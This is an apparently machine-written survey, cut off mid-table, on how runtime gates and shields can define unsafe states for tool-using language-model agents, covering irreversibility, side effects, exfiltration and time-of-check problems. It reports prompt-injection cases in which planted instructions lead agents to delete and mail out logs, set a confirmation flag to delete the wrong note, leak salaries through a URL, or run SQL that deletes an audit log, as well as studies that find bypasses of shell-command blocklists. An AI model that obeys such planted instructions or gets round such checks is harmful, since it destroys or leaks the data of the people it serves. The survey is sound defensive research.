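# Defining unsafe states for tool-using agents through irreversibility and side effects

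## What an unsafe set is and why tool-using agents lack one

An *unsafe set* is the collection of states, or of histories of actions, that a safety mechanism must keep a system from reaching. Engineers of robots and industrial controllers can often specify this set in advance. For example, a robot arm must not touch a person, and a tank must not overflow. A monitoring program can then refuse any command that would lead into the set.

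Language-model agents raise the same problem in software. Such an agent acts through *tool calls*, in which the model outputs the name of a function and its arguments, for instance `send_email(to, body)`, and the surrounding program runs it. Developers often add a *gate*, a program that receives each proposed call before it runs and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. The gate has to separate harmful calls from harmless ones, but nobody has managed to write down the unsafe set for an agent that sends email, runs shell commands and moves money. Designers instead use *proxies*, which are properties that a program can check in place of membership in the set.

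### How a shield uses the set

The simplest examples of unsafe sets come from grids. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery drone that flies from cell to cell over a map with buildings. Each cell is a *state*, meaning everything about the world that matters at one moment. A move north, east, south or west is an *action*, and the sequence of states and actions in one flight is a *trace*. A southwest wind makes the moves uncertain, so a drone that heads north from cell 4A may reach 4B or drift into 5B. Cells 5A and 5B contain a building, so they are the unsafe set in this corner of the map.

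In cell 4A the drone has not hit anything, but the wind can push it into 5B whether it heads north or east, the two moves in the worked example. Refusing only the final move into a building would therefore come too late. Könighofer and colleagues call a state like 4A dangerous, and they find all such states by working backwards from a list of the unsafe cells. Their algorithm adds every cell where each available action could end in a cell already on the list, and it repeats this until a pass adds nothing new. From any remaining cell, the drone can always avoid the unsafe cells. A *shield* is a program that allows only actions that keep the drone in these remaining cells, so it blocks any action after which a crash might no longer be preventable.

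*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), an early paper on shields for learning agents, uses a hot-water tank as an example. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water enters at up to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow with nobody drawing water would bring the tank to 100. The tank is not overflowing at 94 litres, so no list of bad water levels would include that level. The shield's limit is derived from such a list together with a model of how fast the tank fills. The model can be rough, provided that it includes everything the real tank might do, but Alshiekh and colleagues are clear that the method needs one.

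In systems that allow no absolute guarantee of safety, a shield works with probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent on slippery tiles next to lava. For every pair of state and action, their software computes the risk, defined as the probability of ever touching lava if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if the risk is below a threshold, which was 0.01 or 0.001 in their tests. Agents that trained with the shield fell in only a few times, while an unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in. Pranger and Könighofer generate the model for computing these risks automatically from the grid. They describe building such a model for other environments as a formidable challenge, and their tool handles only small state spaces.

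### Safety properties and bad prefixes

The tank's valve rule forbids closing the valve too soon after opening it, so the water level alone can't show whether the rule was broken. Because a rule like this depends on the order of events, an unsafe set may contain histories as well as states. An engineer can turn the histories into states by adding memory to the state. Adding a valve timer to the tank's state gives 602 states in total.

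Only *safety properties* fit this treatment. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes a safety property as stipulating that some "bad thing" does not happen during execution. Formally, let P be the set of all infinite traces that a rule permits. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning u, called a *bad prefix*, such that no continuation of u lies in P. Once a bad prefix has occurred, the violation is visible and no later behaviour can repair it.

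"The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because if the drone has not arrived by then, nothing it does later can fix the violation. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not, because a drone that is still flying after three hours may arrive in the fourth. This matters for gates because a gate must decide from a finite record. A bad prefix has a last step, and blocking that step prevents the violation. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that a gate that never interferes with permitted behaviour can enforce only safety properties.

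### An office assistant with five tools

An AI office assistant might have five tools. `read_file(path)` returns the contents of a file, `run_shell(command)` runs a command on the company's machine, `fetch_url(url)` loads a web page, `send_email(to, body)` sends an email, and `transfer(to, amount)` transfers money. When an employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier's March invoice and let the supplier know, it reads the invoice, makes the transfer and sends the email.

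The example extends one of Ray's, an email and payments assistant under three policies. Transfers to any one recipient must stay under a daily cap. The assistant must send nothing after the user revokes access. No email containing personal data may go to anyone who is not on an approved list. All three are safety properties, and a program can check the first two exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and a flag for the revocation, even though the number of possible recipients is unlimited. So parts of an unsafe set carry over from drones to office work, but the rest does not, for several reasons that compound each other.

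The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states that a shield requires a model of the environment and a specification that a program can check against that model, and that a language-model agent typically has neither.

A state of the assistant's world includes every file on the machine, every mailbox it can write to, the bank's ledger, and the people who read the emails. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) treats language-model agents in the same terms as the drone, with a failure set inside a space of states, and defines an action as any sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models write) up to a maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power of 100 possible emails of just 20 tokens. The best shielding methods can handle billions of states, according to Könighofer and colleagues. They do this partly by discarding features that don't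 affect safety, such as the air temperature around the drone. It is hard to know in advance which features of an email can be discarded, since one sentence in a long, dull message may contain a password. The inability to enumerate states also undermines the reachability measures that reinforcement-learning researchers use for side effects, at least in their original form.

Tool-using agents also lack a *formal semantics*, a machine-readable account of how each call changes the world. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) describes a tool under this protocol as a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema for its input parameters and the code behind it. The schema for `send_email` might require that `to` and `body` be strings, but a program could not determine from it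 that the message leaves the company or cannot be recalled. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) uses a function named `book_flight` to illustrate that the protocol guarantees the form of a request but leaves its meaning to whoever reads the name. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a runtime that governs agents through permissions and policy rules, acknowledges that such a runtime cannot fully infer the consequences of every external capability.

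No algorithm can determine, in general, the consequences of a `run_shell` call from the code it runs. Suppose a program p is dangerous, say because it wipes the accounts folder. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm blocks exactly those programs that behave as p does. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. A finite blacklist also fails, because adding steps that never execute produces endless variants of p. A list of approved programs fails too if it includes an interpreter such as Python, since p can then be passed to the interpreter as input.

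The theorem rules out only a gate that makes neither *misses* (harmful calls it lets through) nor *false blocks* (harmless calls it stops). A gate that refuses `run_shell` altogether lets no dangerous program through that tool, but it makes many false blocks. Real computers also have limited time and memory, and under such limits it becomes decidable whether an agent will ever run the dangerous program. Franco and Gershenson show that this bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems. In practice, some errors are unavoidable, and the designer chooses which ones to accept.

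Without a model, the gate also cannot look ahead, which is what made the shield useful. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an instruction planted in an email or web page can steer an agent through a harmful sequence of calls that each look ordinary. For example, an assistant might read a salary file and then fetch a web page whose address contains the salaries. Reading files and fetching pages are both part of its job. After the first call the assistant is in something like cell 4A, but a gate that judges calls one at a time cannot represent that. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

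The last gap is in the wording of the rules, which can depend on properties the gate cannot compute exactly. Ray's third policy depends on whether an email "contains personal data", which only a *judge*, a model or classifier that estimates such properties, can evaluate. A search for identity numbers would miss the health information in "Maria is out until her scan results are back". "The user wanted this" is even harder to evaluate. The employee wanted the March invoice paid, but perhaps not to the new bank account somebody entered on it last night. Franco and Gershenson go further and treat danger as partly subjective, so Alice may consider a program safe if it harms Bob but not her.

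Having a model translate such rules into logic has not yet closed the gap. On one benchmark in the review by Dantas and colleagues, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The exact range deserves little weight, because the reviewers give the evidence for seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty, and a planning language is quite different from an office policy. Mistranslation is still a problem, because a mistranslated rule compiles and the gate will enforce it.

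### Rebuilding the set by hand

Researchers have supplied the missing parts. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a contract, with one condition on its inputs and another on its result, and writes its rules as logical formulas over traces. One rule requires the agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it. *AutoSpec* (2026) builds its rules from a library of 16 to 24 yes-or-no predicates for each domain. *ProbGuard* (2025) models the agent and its surroundings as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, which restores the kind of model that shields operate on.

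Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, come closest to a full shield. In their file-system sandbox, the state consists of four facts: whether the agent is in the protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation, and whether it has issued a destructive call. Harm occurs if the agent gives itself write permission in production before confirmation and then writes or deletes, or if it deletes something elsewhere and then sends. They computed a shield from accident-free logs of normal operation and placed it in front of seven controllers: a scripted agent and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model at two temperature settings each. Without the shield, the worst controller ended 84.7% of its episodes in harm. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. The unshielded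 largest model carried out a planted instruction to delete and mail out the production logs in 31 of the 39 episodes where it faced one. The shield stopped every attempt and left the model's success rate at its ordinary task unchanged at 55.3%.

These models are small by late-2026 standards, but that matters less than it might seem because the guarantee covers any controller behind the shield. The guarantee depends on what the engineers specified. They chose the predicates, sorted all possible calls into a finite catalogue, listed what each call could lead to, and assumed that the predicates capture everything in the past that affects the next step. Omitting a possible outcome voids the guarantee. When Baheri and Wei removed the confirmation predicate, a statistical test on the logs detected the loss in 4 of the 7 cases with enough data. They say that the test can refute a set of predicates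 but cannot certify one. The zero in 1,050 therefore covers only two kinds of harm that the designers had anticipated, in a sandbox with six actions.

### Five proxies

An office assistant has no such closed catalogue, and its designers mostly settle for something cheaper. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* names irreversible tool calls and permission boundaries as cases where one can still specify the unsafe actions in advance. Those are two of the five proxies in common use:

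- An irreversible action changes something that nobody can afterwards undo or compensate for.
- An external side effect is a change or disclosure that reaches people or systems outside a declared *trust boundary*, the line between whatever counts as inside and everything else.
- Spending uses up money, computing time or another limited resource.
- Exfiltration moves protected data to a recipient who is not entitled to it.
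- A scope violation is an action beyond what the user authorised, whether or not it does any damage.

Each proxy raises two questions. The first is whether the gate can evaluate the proxy before the call runs, using only the tool's name, the arguments and whatever record the gate has kept. The gate can read the amount in `transfer(to, amount)` from the call itself, but whether `run_shell("./cleanup.sh")` destroys anything depends on a script the gate may never have read. The second question is which harms the proxy misses even if the gate evaluates it perfectly. A spending limit of 500 euros blocks a transfer of 5,000 euros, but it allows a transfer of 40 euros to a fraudster and an email that costs nothing and sends the whole customer list to a competitor.

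## What a gate can know before a tool call runs

A gate decides using the information it has when the agent proposes a call. In *Agentao*, for instance, a rule tests the tool's name, the call's arguments, and the runtime state, and applies a set outcome if all three tests pass. Information the tests cannot read cannot affect the decision, so a proxy's usefulness depends on whether the gate has the facts the proxy needs.

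### The gate's inputs

A gate can draw on up to eight kinds of information. Roughly from the most reliable to the least, they are:

- The tool's name comes straight from the call. It reveals a lot about `transfer` and very little about `run_shell`.
- The arguments are just as exact as text, but what they refer to may be unclear. `./cleanup.sh` names a script without showing its contents.
- Past calls are available to any gate that sees all of an agent's calls. It can keep totals, flags and a list of the files the agent has read.
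- The credentials in use limit what the call can do. A database account without write permission cannot delete a table, whatever the query contains.
- A readable copy of the current state, such as the file that a call would overwrite, is accurate when the gate reads it but may be out of date when the call runs.
- A dry run is a trial in which the tool reports what it would do without doing it. Only some tools offer one.
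- Declarations are statements about what a tool does, in its own description or in a registry (a catalogue of tools). They are as accurate as whoever wrote them.
- The user's messages are the only direct evidence of what the user wanted, and using them takes interpretation.

Even a tool call's exact inputs can mislead a gate. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) set up a server whose delete tool ran only if the call contained `confirm=true`, a flag that is supposed to mean somebody has agreed. They asked agents to delete one note, but the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another. When that instruction did not mention the flag, the models still set it and deleted the second note in 127 of 169 attempts. These were low-cost models, but any model that can write a call's arguments can set the flag. A gate should therefore accept consent only from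 a channel that the model cannot write to.

The record of past calls has a different weakness, because it lists the calls the gate allowed, whether or not they took effect. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe an agent that pays an invoice and receives no acknowledgement. Retrying may pay the supplier twice, while assuming success may leave the supplier unpaid. The gate cannot tell whether the payment went through unless the tool provides a way to check. A gate that enforces a spending cap can at least err on the safe side by counting the unconfirmed payment as spent.

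A record of past calls is still useful. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a guard that records whether the agent has read any data. After the agent has read data, the guard requests approval for any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 29 runs, they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. The guard would have requested approval for that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a rule that only separated reading from writing. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the guard requested approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule.

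All 11 extra catches came from treating a web page request as a possible way to send data out. The salary leak in the previous section works this way. The replay covers only one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

Credentials limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't show what the user wanted. The office assistant can use the same login to pay a supplier or a fraudster. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) surveys 39 papers and finds that access rules typically determine whether a type of action is allowed, not whether a particular action should happen now.

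To answer that question, the gate needs the user's messages and a way to tell them apart from other text. Ray took the final call from each of 123 task plans in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, and made two identically worded versions, one where the instruction came from the user and one where it came from a tool's output, where an attacker could have planted it. A judge given only the call can do no better than chance on such pairs. When the judges were also shown where the instruction came from, one with 7 billion parameters identified the unauthorised version 96.7% of the time, one with 3 billion did so 56.1% of the time, and one with half a billion stayed at chance. So the gate has to label every piece of text with who wrote it, and its judge has to be capable of using the label.

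### Shell commands and SQL strings

The simplest gate, which sorts tools into safe and unsafe by name, works for `transfer` but fails for any tool whose argument is itself a program. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback leads it to call `execute_sql`, a tool that runs commands in the database language SQL. The string it passes contains an ordinary query on the table of users, then a semicolon and a second command that deletes the audit log. A harmless call would use the same tool name and differ only in the text of that argument. `run_shell` has the same problem, since it can list a folder or erase it.

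Yuan and colleagues' gate therefore gives the contents of the arguments priority over the tool's name. It extracts all text from the arguments, up to 32 levels of nesting deep, and compares it with 22 patterns of known attacks. It stopped all 48 attacks in the team's own test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were queries with an "or" in their conditions, which resembles a common attack on databases.

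The 48 attacks came from techniques that security researchers had already documented, so this result is weak evidence about new ones. Rashidi reports on a study called ShellSieve, in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands that developers had published on GitHub. The researchers tested each proposed bypass in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the kind of bypass. Franco and Gershenson proved that no finite blacklist can cover every variant of a dangerous program, so these failures are unsurprising, but the study also shows that the variants are easy to find.

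The alternative is to recognise harmless calls and treat everything else as dangerous, but harmless calls are also hard to recognise. A query that starts with `SELECT` appears only to read, but Waghmare and Sufi point out that it can call functions that do other things. Their rules rate a call by the worst the tool can do, and give it a milder rating only if it matches a narrow form specified in advance. This is the right default for safety, but it means that a gate will stop many harmless commands because nobody has written a rule for them.

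### What tool authors declare

Declarations could reduce some of this work. The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's author attach four yes-or-no hints, which indicate whether the tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool is "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside entities. A post by the Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains that the defaults are deliberately pessimistic, so software should assume that a tool without hints can make changes, including destructive ones, and deal with outside entities.

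The post also describes the limits of these hints. A server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so the protocol requires software to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. Errors can also be unintentional, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that a tool's description can depart from its code through ordinary documentation drift. "Outside" may mean outside the company or outside the machine, depending on where the server runs. Each hint also describes only one tool, but the danger of a tool that searches email depends on whether the agent also has a tool for sending information out.

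Many tools have no useful hints. Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints for 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry. Only 12.9% had an applicable destructive hint, since the hint does not apply to tools marked read-only. Authors had marked 3.1% as destructive. One publisher had supplied 45% of the tools and filled in all four hints for each. Among the remaining tools, 47.2% had no hints.

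Waghmare and Sufi tested the hints against their registry, which rates 536 tools from 20 servers on a five-class scale of how hard a call is to undo. They found hints for 481 of these tools and translated those hints into the same classes. Read-only tools went into the mildest class, all other open-world tools went into the most severe, and the rest went into one of two intermediate classes, depending on the destructive hint. The resulting class differed from the registry's rating for 118 of the 481 tools.

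For 61 of those tools, the difference would change what a gate does. Under Waghmare and Sufi's policy, a person must approve any call whose effects the agent could not undo exactly. For 20 of the 61, the registry's ratings would require approval but the hints would not, so a gate that relied on the hints would let them run without asking. Tool authors marked ten of these 20 as read-only, while the registry lists them as irreversible. For the other 41, the hints would require approval but the registry's ratings would not.

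The registry's ratings are drafts written with AI help, so these figures are not error rates for the hints. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry's, and 67 were more severe. If the stricter ratings are closer to the truth, some of the 41 extra requests would be justified. Part of the mismatch doesn't depend on which ratings are right, because no combination of the four hints can express that an action is compensable. The translation therefore couldn't reproduce the registry's rating for any of the 13 tools rated that way.

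The quality of the hints has mattered little in practice because most software ignores them. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 open-source applications and toolkits that connect models to tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool destructive did not affect whether the program asked for approval. They also estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation step. When they paired a sample of destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs ran with no enforced human approval.

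If every application followed the pessimistic defaults and asked for approval unless the tool's author had declared it read-only or non-destructive, the share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Including tools that the researchers' keyword search had missed would raise it to at least 10.6% across all 41 programs. A missing hint would then lead to a prompt, and a destructive call would run without one only if the author had falsely declared the tool safe. But among tools that the keyword search had flagged and reviewers then judged harmless, users would have to answer a prompt in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%.

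### What stays out of view

A gate cannot predict some consequences of a call from the eight inputs. One is the effect of a program passed as an argument, for the reasons that Franco and Gershenson prove. Reading `cleanup.sh` in full helps when the script is short and simple, but the script may start a second program that the gate has not inspected.

A gate may also be unable to detect automation that a tool call triggers. Suppose the assistant saves an invoice in a shared folder, and an accounting program pays every invoice that arrives there. The gate can detect only that the assistant is writing a small file inside the company. *Agentao* explicitly does not aim to guarantee what an external service does after the gate authorises a request, and Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that their classifier handles hidden automation. They let a company rate a tool more severely than the registry does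 and record the reason. This would cover the invoice folder if whoever sets up the gate remembers the accounting program.

People outside the system may also see the result of a call and act on it. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent sends a supplier an offer and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal cancels the offer, but no call available to the agent can undo what the supplier did. The gate can block the offer before the supplier sees it, but it cannot predict what the supplier will do with it.

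Later edits can make a change harder to reverse even when nothing leaves the company. If a gate copies a file before the agent overwrites it, it has reason to consider the change reversible. But if a colleague then works on the new version, restoring the old copy deletes the colleague's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. The gate decides before the colleague makes the edit, so calling an action reversible is partly a prediction about what other people will do.

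### When the state changes after the check

A gate can also be right when it checks and wrong by the time the call runs. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define it for agents that operate a web browser. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent looks at it, and s_u the state when the agent's action takes effect. Write Bind(a, s) for whatever the action a refers to in state s, such as a particular button or price. The agent is vulnerable if

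s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

In one test case from Jiang and colleagues, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500, so the agent decides to buy. While the model is still working out its next step, the price rises to $700, and the agent presses the button as planned. The researchers tried 10 open-source agents on nine constructed cases and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that find a button through its identity in the page's code often coped when the layout changed, whereas agents that click at screen coordinates did not. Neither approach helped with the ticket, because the button was still correct and only the price had changed.

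Their remedy is to record changes to the page while the model is planning and to cancel the action if any were recorded by the moment just before the click. This shortens the dangerous interval from several seconds to about a tenth of a second but cannot eliminate it. Results for agents in general are more modest. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) combined three countermeasures on a benchmark of 66 tasks and reduced the rate of such flaws in executed runs from 12% to 8%.

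Asking a person to approve a tool call lengthens the time between the gate's check and the call. The gate that Yuan and colleagues built pauses the agent for up to five minutes while a reviewer reads the call. Files, prices and account details can change during the pause, so a gate that refers calls to people should read the state again after the approval.

Operating systems have dealt with the same problem for decades, and Jiang and colleagues describe two of the standard solutions. First, a program can keep using the object it checked instead of looking it up again by name. A gate that has read `cleanup.sh` could run the copy it read, so that nobody can swap the file in between. Second, the check and the action can be a single operation. If the ticket shop's tool accepted a maximum price as an argument, the shop could compare the price and sell the ticket in one step. The gate cannot add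 this protection by itself, because the tool has to accept such an argument.

Calls that run in parallel can invalidate each other's checks. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Each booking fits the budget on its own, but the total of 1,600 exceeds it. When the agent cancels the trip, it gets a refund for the hotel but not for the flight. A gate can prevent this with its own records if it reserves the money when it approves the first call, before it checks the second.

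Rashidi finds that systems often check permissions and tool declarations once and then trust them indefinitely. But a permission can outlast the task it was granted for, and a server can change what a tool does after the user has installed it. Sometimes an action runs before the check is complete. Early versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run a project's code before the user had answered the dialog asking whether to trust the project. Anthropic has since fixed this.

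### Which policies a gate can enforce

Ray shows exactly what a gate can guarantee from its inputs when it must decide before an irreversible call commits. The gate receives the proposed call and the history of calls that have taken effect. It can also query a fixed list of *predicates*, which are yes-or-no questions about the history and the call. For the theorem, Ray assumes that the answers are always correct.

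Ray asks two things of the gate. It must be *sound*, meaning that whatever the agent proposes, the calls that take effect never form a bad prefix. And it must be *transparent*, meaning that if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate lets every one of them through unchanged. Call a finite history a *good prefix* if some continuation of it is permitted. For any policy that permits at least one trace, Ray proves that a sound and transparent gate exists if and only if

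- the policy is a safety property, and
- an algorithm with access to the predicates can decide whether a given history is a good prefix.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate. The gate adds the proposed call to the history, runs the algorithm on the extended history, and blocks the call if that history is not a good prefix. For the other direction, suppose that the policy is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden trace whose every finite beginning could still continue in a permitted way. Suppose the agent proposes this trace one call at a time. At each step, a compliant agent could have made the same calls, including the proposed one, so a transparent gate must allow it. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden trace and is not sound. A sound and transparent gate also provides the algorithm in the second condition, because anyone who has the gate can test a history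 by running it through the gate and checking whether any call is blocked.

Ray's example of an unenforceable policy is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm, but if it allows the payment, it can do nothing when the confirmation never comes. A monitor that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce this policy, but Ray's gate must allow or block the payment immediately. A designer can often avoid this problem by changing the policy. For example, "No payment without an earlier confirmation" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it with one flag per payment.

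Ray's three policies for the email and payments assistant show where the predicates apply. P1 keeps personal data from unapproved recipients, P2 caps daily transfers, and P3 forbids sending anything after the user revokes access.

The gate can compute P2 and P3 from the running totals and the flag described earlier, plus one outside fact for each. P2 needs the date, which has to come from a clock the agent cannot influence, since an agent that could change the date could give itself a new allowance. P3 needs a reliable signal that the user has revoked access. Ray also proves that an algorithm can analyse rules of this kind before deployment.

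The gate checks P1 partly by computation and partly by judgment. Looking up the recipient on the approved list is exact, and if the recipient is there, the gate doesn't need to examine the email. Otherwise, it has to judge whether the text contains personal data. The theorem covers P1 only if this judgment is always right. No available judge is that accurate, so in practice the gate has two error rates instead of a guarantee, one for misses and one for false blocks. Reducing either usually increases the other.

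The theorem also leaves out some difficulties described above. It treats a blocked call as having no effect, although a real agent may respond by trying another route. It includes facts about the outside world, such as the date, only as data attached to the call at the time of the check. If a ticket's price changes after the check, the gate will have correctly applied the policy to an outdated price.

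All five proxies combine computing and judging in the same way, but in very different proportions:

| Proxy | Read from the call | Kept in the gate's own record | Needed from elsewhere | Left to a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Tool and target | Whether a snapshot exists | Current state; credentials that permit restoring it; declarations; a dry run if the tool offers one | What a script or query will do |
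| External side effect | Recipient or address | Earlier calls that gave outsiders access | The trust boundary; sharing settings; the open-world hint | Whether a script will contact anyone outside |
| Spending | Amount and payee | Running totals and reserved sums | A trusted clock; the current price or a quote | How much a program will use before it stops |
| Exfiltration | Recipient and content | Which protected data the agent has read | A list of who may receive which data | Whether the content reveals protected data, including in paraphrase |
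| Scope violation | Tool, target and amount | Approvals, revocations and completed steps | The user's messages, labelled as the user's; the credentials in use | Whether the user wanted this action |

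## Irreversible actions

Whether anyone can undo an action depends on which actions are available afterwards. Researchers in automated planning, who study how a program can find a sequence of actions that leads from one state to another, made this idea precise before language models could call tools. They care about reversibility because an irreversible action may lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached.

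### Restoring the prior state

Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, use a simple planning model. A state s is the set of facts that are currently true. An action a has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, a set add(a) of facts that it makes true, and a set del(a) of facts that it makes false. Running a in state s produces the state

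a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Let S be the set of states under consideration. The action a is *uniformly reversible* in S if there is a single sequence of actions π such that, for every state s in S where a can run, π can run in a[s] and

π[a[s]] = s.

The sequence π is a *reverse plan*.

Whether an action is reversible in this sense depends on S. Suppose a state records only whether an invoice is marked as paid. The action `unmark` requires the mark and removes it, while `mark` has no preconditions and adds it. `mark` always reverses `unmark`, because the invoice must have had the mark before. But `unmark` reverses `mark` only if the invoice started without the mark. If S contains both states, `mark` leads to the same state from either one, so no fixed plan can restore both, and undoing `mark` requires a record of the earlier state. A tool that overwrites a file works like `mark`, so a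 gate cannot classify it as reversible without checking whether a copy of the old file exists.

Searching for a reverse plan is also hard. Faber and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether an action has a short reverse plan that works in every state is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. For an office assistant, the bigger problem is that the search needs a complete list of facts and actions, and no such list exists.

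### Authority, cost, time and witnesses

The planning model makes three assumptions that do not hold for tool calls. It lets π use any available action, regardless of who would have to carry it out or what resources it would require. It also assumes that nobody else acts in the meantime, and that returning to state s leaves no lasting effects.

*Reversible* here means that someone with the means and the authority can restore the prior state exactly. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which an action is irreversible if the software running the agent cannot restore the prior state alone. Deleting a file from a remote store outside that software's control is therefore irreversible, even if the store's administrator could restore the file in a minute. The stricter test suits a gate, which cannot rely on the administrator. Under this test, the same deletion can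 be reversible for one agent and irreversible for another.

An action is *compensable* if it has no exact inverse but someone can still reach an acceptable state with bounded loss. For example, an agent that books the wrong flight can cancel it and lose the fee. Whether an action is compensable or irreversible depends on what the affected people accept, which a program cannot determine from the tool call.

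Time limits complicate all three classes. For *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) held workshops in which 12 experts revised a list of the possible consequences of actions in mobile apps. The researchers had started with three levels of reversibility, which were instant, in several steps, and only with outside help. The experts concluded that this was far too simple. Some messaging apps let a user retract a message for two minutes. A customer can cancel an order before it ships but has to return the goods afterwards. An undo window also helps only if somebody notices the mistake before it closes, so a gate that treats a message as reversible relies on the sender rereading it within two minutes.

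Finally, restoring the state does not erase what people have learned. A reader may remember a message after the agent deletes it, and a confirmation email may remain after an order is cancelled. Waghmare and Sufi therefore set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, the agent or its user must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A detailed audit log can satisfy the first condition, but it does not ensure the other two.

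### Where two classifications draw the line

Two classifications from 2026 turn these considerations into labels for tool calls. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes, and Waghmare and Sufi use five, numbered R0 to R4. Applied to the same actions, the two sets of definitions agree at the ends and part ways in the middle:

| Action | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi |
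|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | Idempotent (no change to the world) | R0, no effect |
| Editing a private file after saving a copy | Reversible | R1, restorable |
| Booking a ticket that allows cancellation for a fee | Compensable | R2, compensable |
| Changing who may open a folder | Reversible, if the agent can put the old setting back | R3, hard to recover |
| Emailing a customer | Compensable, by sending a correction | R4, irreversible |
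| Deleting the only copy of some data | Irreversible | R4, irreversible |

The schemes classify email differently because they have different purposes. Zhai and colleagues want to know how much extra work results when a user changes the request while the agent is working. If an earlier action conflicts with the new request, the agent has nothing to repair when the action changed nothing, must run the inverse when the action is reversible, and must do some unavoidable repair when it is compensable. If the action is irreversible, nothing the agent does next can fully satisfy the new request. An invitation that names the old venue is compensable under this scheme, because a second email can name the new one.

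Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the agent can delete the stored message, because a second email cannot undo a disclosure such as sending the salary list to a customer. Their suggested policy lets an agent take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it notifies the user. For R2 actions, the agent should either ask first or use a budget approved in advance. It should ask before every R3 action and never take an R4 action on its own initiative.

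A gate that blocked only actions that Zhai and colleagues call irreversible would let the assistant email anyone, while one that followed Waghmare and Sufi would require explicit authorisation for every message to an outsider. The second policy is broad, since 115 of the 203 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry that have any effect are in R4.

Some designers use a few broad categories instead of a fine scale. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which a person supervises web agents, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is labeled "maybe" because its effect depends on the button, so a language model decides whether to ask for approval. This keeps the rules short but leaves the model to judge the cases that are hard to classify.

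### How POLAR scores a call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, come closest to bringing the planners' definition into a gate. POLAR looks for a reverse plan before each call that would change something, scores the plan, and refuses the call if the score is too low. It has no general model of the world to search. Instead, a person whom Kang and colleagues call the curator annotates each tool in advance with one or more of five relations:

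| Relation | Meaning | Score of the undo step |
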